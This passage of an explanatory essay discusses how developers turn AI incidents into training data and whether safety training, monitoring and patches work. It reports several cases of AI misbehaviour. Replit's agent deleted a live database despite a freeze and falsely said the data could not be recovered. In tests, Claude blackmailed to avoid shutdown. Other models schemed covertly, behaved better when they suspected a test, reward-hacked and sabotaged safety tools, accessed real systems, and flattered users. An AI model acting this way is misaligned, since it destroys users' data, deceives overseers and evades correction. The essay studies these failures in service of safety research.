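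A limit based on risk would disrupt users less than one based on length. For example, when a monitor detects growing despair or delusion, the product could switch to a fresh copy of the model that receives a short factual summary instead of the whole conversation. The summary would describe the danger but leave out the hundreds of turns in which the model agreed with the user. The monitor is the weak point, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. A generous fixed limit on emotionally intense conversations, ending with a referral to a person, could cover cases the monitor misses without restricting long coding and writing sessions.

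## Turning one incident into many training scenarios

Limits on conversation length and memory reduce a model's exposure to dangerous situations, but they don't change how it behaves in them. To change its behaviour, a developer needs training examples, and an incident supplies only one. A model trained on that transcript alone may learn to be careful only around the same names, files and phrases. The developer therefore has to work out what went wrong and invent many other situations where the same failure could happen.

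In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent, which builds software from instructions in ordinary English, to make an app for SaaStr, his online community for software entrepreneurs. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and according to SaaStr he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the live app's real data on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it himself.

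### Establishing what happened

Published accounts of an incident often get basic facts wrong. For example, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written database entry, describes the data loss as permanent. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 records of incidents involving AI agents with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records and found that the sources contradicted two others. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

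The agent's explanation is weak evidence too. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, but it wrote this afterwards, in answer to a question, and the explanation may not describe what led to the deletion. When Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in tests by Wang and colleagues, its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 sessions.

Investigators therefore need the conversation state at the moment of the deletion and a log of every command. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) consider existing reporting processes inadequate for understanding agent incidents and recommend what developers should keep for investigators. The three researchers look for causes in the system itself, in its circumstances (such as hidden instructions in a document) and in cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request).

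### Testing the suspected cause

Wang and colleagues suspected that the Replit deletion happened because the agent's development work and the live app shared a database. To test this, they recreated the situation offline. An agent had to fix a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's tests used the live database, so running them to check the fix would wipe all 1,206 executive records. The control was identical except that the tests used a temporary database.

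Five current models wiped the records in about half of their sessions, but never in the 15 control sessions. The shared database is therefore enough to cause the harm with today's models, but the original deletion may have happened differently. In the copy, the agent destroys the data as a side effect of a routine test, whereas SaaStr describes destructive commands that followed empty query results. Wang and colleagues did not have Replit's logs, so they could not tell which account is right.

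They also changed one element at a time in the replications where each model had failed most often. Some of these were based on other incidents. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message only lowered this to 67% to 80%. Naming the danger and its consequence in a note after each tool result worked better. With that note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, though the rate for the other models was as high as 62%. A neutral note of the same length made little difference.

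The transcripts help to explain this. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions from two of the models, a tool result had already revealed the danger, for example by listing files that were only empty placeholders, but the agent wrote nothing about the danger before it acted. In many of these cases, the agents seem not to have recognised that a routine step was destructive, and repeating a rule against destructive steps would not fix that.

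### Choosing the lesson

The developer now has to state the fault in general terms, and the wording determines what goes into the training set. Here are two possible lessons from the Replit case, with the behaviour each would teach.

| Situation | "Do not delete databases" | "Take no irreversible step without permission" |
|---|---|---|
| A routine test would wipe live records | Do not run it | Ask first |
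| The user asks the agent to delete an old test database | Refuse, wrongly | Delete it, because the user has given permission |
| The agent is about to email 5,000 customers | No guidance | Ask first |
| During a freeze, the agent wants to edit a file it could easily restore | No guidance | Go ahead, wrongly |

Training on the narrow lesson would mean using scenarios mostly about databases, and would probably produce a model that refuses legitimate deletions. The broad lesson would add scenarios about emails, payments and overwritten photographs, but it would still miss part of the incident, because Lemkin had forbidden all changes, including reversible ones. Other scenarios should therefore teach the agent to follow a standing instruction until the user lifts it. The experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest scenarios in which the agent has to find out what a command will affect before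 running it, since an agent that doesn't realise a test will wipe live data has no reason to ask for permission.

All of these lessons could still be wrong. Wang and colleagues catalogued an incident in which an assistant compressed a long conversation to save space. This removed the user's instruction to suggest deletions but not make them, and the assistant then deleted more than 200 emails. If Lemkin's warnings disappeared from the agent's context in a similar way, training it to respect freezes would not have helped, and the fix would have been to keep the warnings in its context. Investigators would need the logs to tell whether this happened.

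### What Replit changed

Replit announced changes to its product but no retraining of the model. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development and production databases automatically and to provide better tools for restoring data. Replit's release notes *August 1, 2025* and *September 5, 2025* record that the agent gained access to the company's documentation and that users got a mode for planning work with the agent before it builds anything.

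Separating the databases removes the danger whether or not the agent recognises it. Giving the agent access to the documentation is a sensible response to the false claim about recovery, since the agent previously had no reliable information about it. But SaaStr points out that a planning mode does not enforce a freeze once the agent is back at work. Replit's changes also do not protect people who use similar agents elsewhere. A model developer still has reason to train on the incident, because the same model may be used in thousands of projects whose owners have not separated their databases.

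### Building the training set

Suppose the developer has chosen the lesson about standing instructions. A model can write scenarios that vary the setting, the wording of the instruction, the language, the stakes and the length of the conversation. Ten settings, four wordings, five languages, three levels of stakes and three lengths give 1,800 combinations. In one, a Spanish-speaking accountant tells an agent to leave last year's invoices alone, and 80 messages later asks it to fix a total that depends on them. Choosing combinations at random keeps the model from writing the most obvious story repeatedly.

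Changing a scenario's setting probably matters more than changing its wording. When Wang and colleagues replicated 96 incidents, differences between individual replications explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm. The type of root cause explained only 18%, so two incidents with the same type of root cause could produce very different failure rates.

Each dangerous scenario also needs a harmless version in which the agent should do the work. For the Replit case, this could be the same project with a temporary test database and no freeze. Without harmless versions, the model may learn to stop whenever it sees the word "database". Murray and colleagues tested this approach on Tülu 3, which had learned to deny real inventions as well as false ones. Adding correctly answered questions about real inventions reduced the wrongful denials, and the model still rejected over 90%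 of the false claims.

The developer then writes good responses for the model to train on, or rewards the model for producing them. In the Replit scenario, a good response would explain that the tests will wipe the executives table and ask whether to use a copy. Including the reason for the caution is meant to help the model apply it where there are no tests or tables, though training may not achieve this. If the developer uses rewards, a program should check the state of the database, since the agent's report may be false. The program must also reward finished work in the harmless partner scenarios, or an agent that does nothing will get a perfect score.

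Some scenarios will be unrealistic. Wang and colleagues banned tool names like "delete_prod_db", which would reveal what they were testing, and rejected scenarios with pressure or prohibitions that the original report did not mention. A model from a different company then checked whether an agent doing the task normally would run into the danger. In a trial of 26 replications, these checks rejected all 8 faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. A filter this strict may leave mostly conventional scenarios. It could easily reject the real incident as too far-fetched because of its eleven warnings in capital letters.

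Finally, the developer keeps some scenarios out of training to use as a test. These should be whole families, such as everything involving payments. If the developer instead holds out a random tenth, almost every test case will have a near-copy in the training set, and a model that has memorised the copies will appear to have learned the lesson.

### Measuring diversity and realism

Generated scenarios can look alike even when there are thousands of them. One way to detect this is to sort them into kinds and calculate the effective number of kinds,

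1/(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²),

where each *p* is the share of scenarios that belong to one kind. Ten equally common kinds give an effective number of 10. If 910 of 1,000 scenarios are about databases and nine other kinds have ten each, the effective number is only about 1.2.

More diverse training data does not always improve results. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models, which flag misbehaviour by other models, on different numbers of datasets, each covering a different type of failure. It then tested the guards on a type missing from their training. Adding datasets consistently helped them recognise scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but had no effect or made them worse on some other failures.

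*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured diversity by whether one model or several wrote the training data. It put harmful questions to the trained models and scored the quality and harmfulness of their replies. Data from a single source increased the risk of harm for a small Llama model, while data from several sources increased it for a version with 70 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't assume that adding data from another model will make the trained model safer. Neither study varied the situations within one type of failure, which is what a developer expanding a single incident would do.

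Using several generators is still worth testing, because models learn a generator's writing habits along with the intended behavior. In the training data for Tülu 3, the word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset. Murray and colleagues found that the finished model sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code that nobody had asked for. If one generator writes all the dangerous scenarios in polished prose and real users supply the harmless ones, the model could learn to be careful only when it sees polished prose. The same generators should therefore write both kinds of scenario. The developer can check for leftover clues by removing the danger from each scenario and testing whether a classifier can still identify which ones contained it. If the classifier does better than chance, the model could be using the same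 clues.

Realism is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues had a second model rebuild 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed at similar rates in both sets, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the originals. But only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same result in both sets, recurring either in both or in neither. Developers should therefore build several independent versions of an incident before drawing conclusions from any of them.

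Some details also matter much more than others. In four replications, Wang and colleagues had accidentally added a remark about scoring or a deadline that wasn't in the original reports. Removing it made almost no difference, as harm occurred in 27 of 59 sessions before and 27 of 57 after. By contrast, 11 replications had failed because the reports left out something about the product, such as that it displayed images automatically. Restoring those details reproduced the harm in 8 of them. These experiments tested models without training them, so they show which details are needed to reproduce the failure but don't show which details make training work better.

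### Reconstructing fatal car crashes

Developers of self-driving cars have reconstructed rare disasters for years. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Excluding those with missing records, unsuitable roads or no ordinary passenger vehicle that a simulated Waymo could replace left 72. An outside engineering firm worked out the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing that Waymo was the client or how it would use the results.

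The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's driving software. In some crashes they could replace either driver, so the 72 crashes gave 91 simulations. They ran each simulation five times and reported the worst result.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected action started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
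| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row is less surprising than it looks, because the software avoided many of those crashes simply by stopping at red lights or staying in its lane. The second row is a harder test. In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind. Waymo ran the study itself and reconstructed each crash in only one way, although police records often fit several reconstructions. When a traffic light's timing was uncertain, the researchers tried different times half a second apart and kept the worst outcome. Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging the software on these crashes alone could lead engineers to fit it to those cases. Waymo therefore considers adding every crash it observes to a larger library of thousands of scenarios.

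Newer tools can vary an event much more freely. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and can generate situations its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* comes closest to the procedure for language models. It finds rare events in real driving records, reconstructs them, creates variations and uses reward-based training to improve how the driving software handles them.

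### Why conversations are harder to simulate

Investigators who know a vehicle's speed and direction can largely predict its path from physics. When they don't know how the other driver would have reacted, they can make a cautious assumption. Scanlon and colleagues had the other vehicle continue without braking or swerving, which usually makes a crash harder to avoid. There is no equally cautious assumption for a conversation. A simulated user who repeats the victim's original messages regardless of the model's replies may be easier to help than a real person who would have become angry or hidden things.

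Simulating human reactions takes a lot of work even in driving. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared how Waymo's software and a simulated human, who was sober and always watching the danger, handled reconstructed emergencies. In 16 of them, the software prevented 12 crashes and the simulated human prevented 10. Waymo's researchers needed data from real crashes and near-crashes to build the human model, even though it only has to predict when and how hard someone will brake or steer in the last few seconds. Simulating a teenager in distress is harder because the model has to predict what the teenager will reveal, whom they will trust and whether they will come back the next day.

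The Replit incident falls between these extremes. Investigators can run the same database software in a test and get the same deletion, but they have to invent whatever parts of Lemkin's nine days of conversation they don't have.

### Using private conversations

When a chatbot has harmed someone, the most informative training material may be a record of the worst weeks of that person's life. Language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data, so a model trained on the record could repeat sentences from it in a stranger's chat. Removing the person's name may not be enough to protect them, as with incident reports.

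It is safer to let a few investigators study the original conversation and give the generator only a description of the conditions that led to the failure. The description may leave out a detail that mattered, so the investigators should test the old model on both the real conversation and the invented one. If it gives a dangerous reply in 3% of attempts on the real conversation and about 3% on the invented one, the invented one has probably kept the important features. If the rate falls to zero on the invented one, something is missing, and the investigators should go back to the original before anyone trains on the replacement.

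## Whether training on invented cases prevents real failures

Training on invented scenarios is useful only if it changes what the model does in real situations. The model may learn a principle, such as asking before an irreversible step, and apply it wherever it is relevant. Or it may learn surface features of the training cases. According to Murray and colleagues, Tülu 3 did this when it began denying real inventions because of the form of the question. To find out which the model has learned, researchers have to train it on one kind of situation and test it on another.

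### Early adversarial training

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, made an early attempt in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They wanted a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury. A second model, a classifier, rejected any continuation that seemed to describe one. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those misses. This is called adversarial training because the training cases come from a deliberate search for failures.

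On ordinary stories, the classifier with a strict threshold already cut the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, near the lowest rate the researchers could measure. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a special search tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But contractors still typically needed less than an hour to get an injury past a classifier that rarely failed on ordinary stories.

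Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported a worse outcome in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well when testers imitated it but still misbehaved when the real one appeared. Because the researchers planted the fault themselves, the experiment shows that safety training can hide a failure, but not that it usually does. More recent work has tried to teach models the reasons for good behaviour, in the hope that reasons will generalise better than examples.

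### Teaching Claude the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training against one known failure. In 2025 Anthropic had reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, an AI agent learns that someone is about to shut it down and finds emails revealing that this person is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the person up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary of the later research, *Teaching Claude why*.

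Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the cause was a gap in the safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat, with no tools for the model to use. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the name.

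The most direct remedy was to train on near copies of the test. Claude wrote scenarios with the same structure, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do anything unethical. Training Sonnet 4 on them lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged the model to think about its values, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI also declined in these transcripts, but was more likely to explain why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

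In another set of training data, a user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked the AI for advice. The AI had no tools and took no action, so these conversations looked very different from the test.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near copies in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
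| Near copies in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training produced the same score, so the test cannot show which taught the model more. In an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on near copies of the test did little to reduce misconduct elsewhere. Training on near copies also made the test less useful, because a model can now score well while the wider problem remains.

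The training worked only if the advice in the responses was good. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training. A developer who copied the method but used mediocre responses might conclude that it doesn't work.

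In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, then gave it ordinary chat training. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because the starting model was different. Adding descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat training also produced a small but significant improvement on the test.

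The controlled comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why* are good evidence that some safety training teaches more than surface features. But Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work, and they do not expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if other training rewards cheating. They also say they cannot rule out situations where Claude would take catastrophic action that their audits would miss.

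### How far the lessons carry

Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful about experience at the same company, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since several of the many datasets Kutasov and colleagues tried barely helped. They also found a sign of narrow learning in Claude Opus 4.5, which gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

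*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested whether a model that learned to respect restrictions in one task would also respect them in another. Under restricted permissions, the safety-trained model committed no violations in 48 attempts at its training task, but it committed violations in 27 of 48 attempts at a resource-allocation task excluded from training. On that second task, the base model committed violations in 29 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance, and a model trained only to do the first task well committed them in 36. Safety training therefore avoided the increase in violations that task training caused, but there is little sign that it taught the model to respect restrictions in general.

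Using several tests during development can make a fix broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The models had two to seven billion parameters. The agents had to improve three to five different benchmarks at once. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

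(trained score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the shares. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others.

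For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods did better than the original models in almost all audits with Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another. Methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a shorter account of the work, notes that Petri is only a substitute for observing real misconduct, and that the researchers did not check whether the gains would persist after extensive reward-based training on other tasks.

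That omission matters because commercial models go through extensive training for coding and other skills. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studied an approach similar to Anthropic's document training. The approach helped under favourable conditions, but a small amount of conflicting data later on could override it. Its benefits also carried over inconsistently to behaviours that developers cannot demonstrate directly, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reward-based training, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it probably reinforced the documents' effect. The stress tests are also limited because they mainly used one simple setting and usually trained only one model per condition.

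### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train away scheming. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding important information. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of principles against deception and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training and together covered more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

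A reduction of about thirtyfold on unfamiliar tests is better evidence of generalisation than exists for most safety training. But some serious failures remained, and further red-teaming found more misbehaviour. When researchers gave a model a hidden goal before the anti-scheming training, the training only partly stopped the model from pursuing it.

The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it learns during training to recognise 95% of tests, its measured rate will fall from 10% to 0.5%, even though it still misbehaves 10% of the time when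 it believes a situation is real.

The same problem affects the blackmail test. According to Anthropic's summary, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received a perfect score. But Haiku 4.5's safety report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, withheld the full results for blackmail and two similar scenarios because the model often remarked that it was in a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives a similar explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean score.

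Later models may suspect they are being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The researchers used it to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not mention it. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are more convincing than the perfect scores of later models, because Sonnet 4 had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the test. Even so, training on 10,000 near copies of the test could have taught Sonnet 4 what such tests look like. This objection applies less to the advice conversations, because they do not resemble the test.

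The blackmail scenario was also meant to give researchers something vivid to describe to policymakers, according to a member of Anthropic's alignment team quoted in Willison (2026). It was never a forecast of ordinary use. After developers had made progress on it, Anthropic published new case studies in which leading models from several companies altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them. These are all plausible workplace failures, and a good score on the blackmail test did not show whether a model would avoid them.

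### When narrow training spreads harm

Training on invented cases can also make a model worse in situations that have nothing to do with them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selection of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including answers that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the difference came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

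The effect can be large in other models and with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty afterwards reduced that share only to 20–25%.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that the competing theories are hard to compare because each is based on different models and training data. The type of harm also depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things, so a single misalignment score would hide this difference.

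Safety training doesn't normally teach bad advice, but it can do so by accident. If a developer turns the Replit incident into a reward-based exercise and the scoring program has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this risk in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using real coding exercises from Claude's development. Their model learned to cheat on the exercises and began to misbehave elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported that the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

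MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied standard safety training based on chat. The model behaved well in chat-like tests, but its misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did telling the model during the exercises that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour stopped. As with the insecure code, the meaning of an action in the training examples seems to have mattered as much as the action itself.

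Good behaviour may spread in the same way. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training a model on a narrow set of examples that followed a constitution also reduced harmful replies in safety categories missing from those examples. The model had previously been trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, so it had plenty of room to improve. The statistical tests also treated five replies to one prompt as five independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Even so, the result supports the finding that advice to users can improve an agent's behaviour.

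### A better average with the same tail

A large improvement on invented cases may do little for users if the real failures come from another kind of input.

Suppose a billion conversations include 10,000 of a kind the developer has thought of and 1,000 of a kind nobody has. Before training, the model fails in 1% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Training cuts the first rate to 0.01% and leaves the second unchanged.

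| Situation | Conversations | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the invented cases | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Not covered | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 11,000 | 500 | 401 |

The developer's test would show a hundredfold improvement, but the number of people harmed would fall by only a fifth. If the training also raised the second failure rate from 40% to 50%, the total harmed would be 501, and the benefit would disappear. Training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast does not solve this problem, because that method also needs the dangerous kinds of input in its training data.

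Williams and colleagues' comparison with real traffic suggests that this problem occurs in practice. OpenAI's standard test predicted the direction of changes in real use only about half the time, even though its prompts came from real users. Invented scenarios are less closely connected to real use than those prompts, so scores on them are probably no better at predicting such changes.

The worst failures pose a further problem because developers cannot safely rehearse them. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really succeed in acting against human control. Developers can let an agent try to copy itself out of a sealed test environment, but the environment is designed to prevent escape. They therefore have to train on safe situations and hope that the lesson carries over to dangerous ones, although a capable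 model may be able to tell the difference.

### Evidence from real use

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing two versions of a model that served similar users and differed only in safety training. The available figures on real use do not separate the effect of safety training from the effects of other changes between models.

Those figures do show that serious misbehaviour can be rare in practice even when tests produce it often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says automated monitors found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions and being clearly dishonest in fewer than two per million. In a much harsher test, which supplied the start of a destructive action as if the model had written it, the model continued destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for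 Opus 4.6. The low monitoring rates are encouraging, but they include only the misbehaviour that the monitors detected. A rate of just under one in 10,000 would also mean almost 100,000 cases in a billion completions.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

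These incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use because the models were doing hacking exercises, ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products and had false information about where they were. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents only partly to the test environment. It also identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier safety reports. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions, after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

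Kutasov and colleagues report using their methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, so Opus 4.7 had presumably received training of this kind. That training did not prevent a known fault from causing real damage in an unusual setting. The incidents also show that a model does not always behave better when it suspects a test. It may do so in a test of ethics, but in a hacking exercise it may attack a real company because it believes the exercise is simulated and nobody can get hurt.

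### Training in advance, with monitoring behind it

The best argument for training in advance is that, unlike a filter or a rule about databases, it can protect against situations nobody has listed. Kutasov and colleagues improved an agent's behaviour with conversations that involved no agents, and Schoen and colleagues reduced covert actions in environments not included in training. Training can also take place before anyone is hurt, and three million tokens of advice is a tiny amount of data for a company that trains large models. Waiting for real cases would be hard to justify when invented ones can prevent even a fraction of the harm.

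*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that much of this effort is misdirected. It claims that safety training can leave an agent less safe than before, and cites an account-deletion test in which this happened. It also claims that a model cannot learn safe behaviour from examples that leave out what the user intends and has authority to do. For example, the right response to "delete this account" depends on whether the account belongs to the person asking. If that information is missing, the same words require different actions in different cases, and the model can only learn a surface clue that happens to match the right answer.

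The second claim is correct but limited, because a developer can often supply the missing information or have other software check permissions. It also does not apply to incidents like the one at Replit, where the user had stated the restriction repeatedly. The stronger objection to relying on training is that nobody can verify that it has worked in the situations that matter most. A model could pass every available test because it has learned the principle, because it recognises tests, or because it has not yet met the input that triggers the failure.

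In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most models of the time fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues similarly call their methods useful but insufficient, and recommend aggressive monitoring during training. After the July incidents, Anthropic changed its testing as well as its training. It added a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

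A monitor can greatly reduce the harm that remains after training. If a model fails once in a million tasks and a monitor stops 90% of those failures, the combined rate is one in 10 million. But the 90% has to apply to the failures that training didn't remove. A monitor trained on the same invented scenarios as the model may catch 90% of failures in familiar situations but very few in unfamiliar ones, where training is also least likely to have removed them. Developers should therefore build and test monitors on cases that weren't used to train the model.

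Monitors that read a model's output may also become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team is therefore developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

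## Patches after incidents and whether they hold

When training and monitoring both miss a failure, the developer has to keep it from happening again while people are still using the product. A patch can change the model's weights, its instructions, the filters around it or the product it belongs to. The speeds in this table are approximate.

| Patch | Speed | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
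| New instructions | Hours | Behaviour in products that use those instructions | The tendency in the weights, which can return if the model ignores the instructions |
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Faults that arrived with the latest update | Faults the earlier version already had |
| Filter | Hours to weeks | Requests and replies the filter recognises | The model's readiness to answer anything that gets past the filter |
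| Product limit | Hours to weeks | Every failure in situations the product no longer allows | The fault in all other situations |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Possibly the cause, even in situations nobody listed | Whatever the training cases missed, plus any new fault they taught |
| Withdrawal | Days | All use of the product | Copies that other people run |

Replit's separation of test and live databases was a limit built into the product. Withdrawing a vaccine or a hosted chatbot is the most complete patch, but a company that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

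### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which it says quickly removed much of the harm, and on Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting a few days could reach a very large number of people.

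The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

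OpenAI's standard tests of the update had given good results. A small group of users who tried it before release also seemed to like it, but users would be expected to like a model that tells them what they want to hear. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing too readily, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

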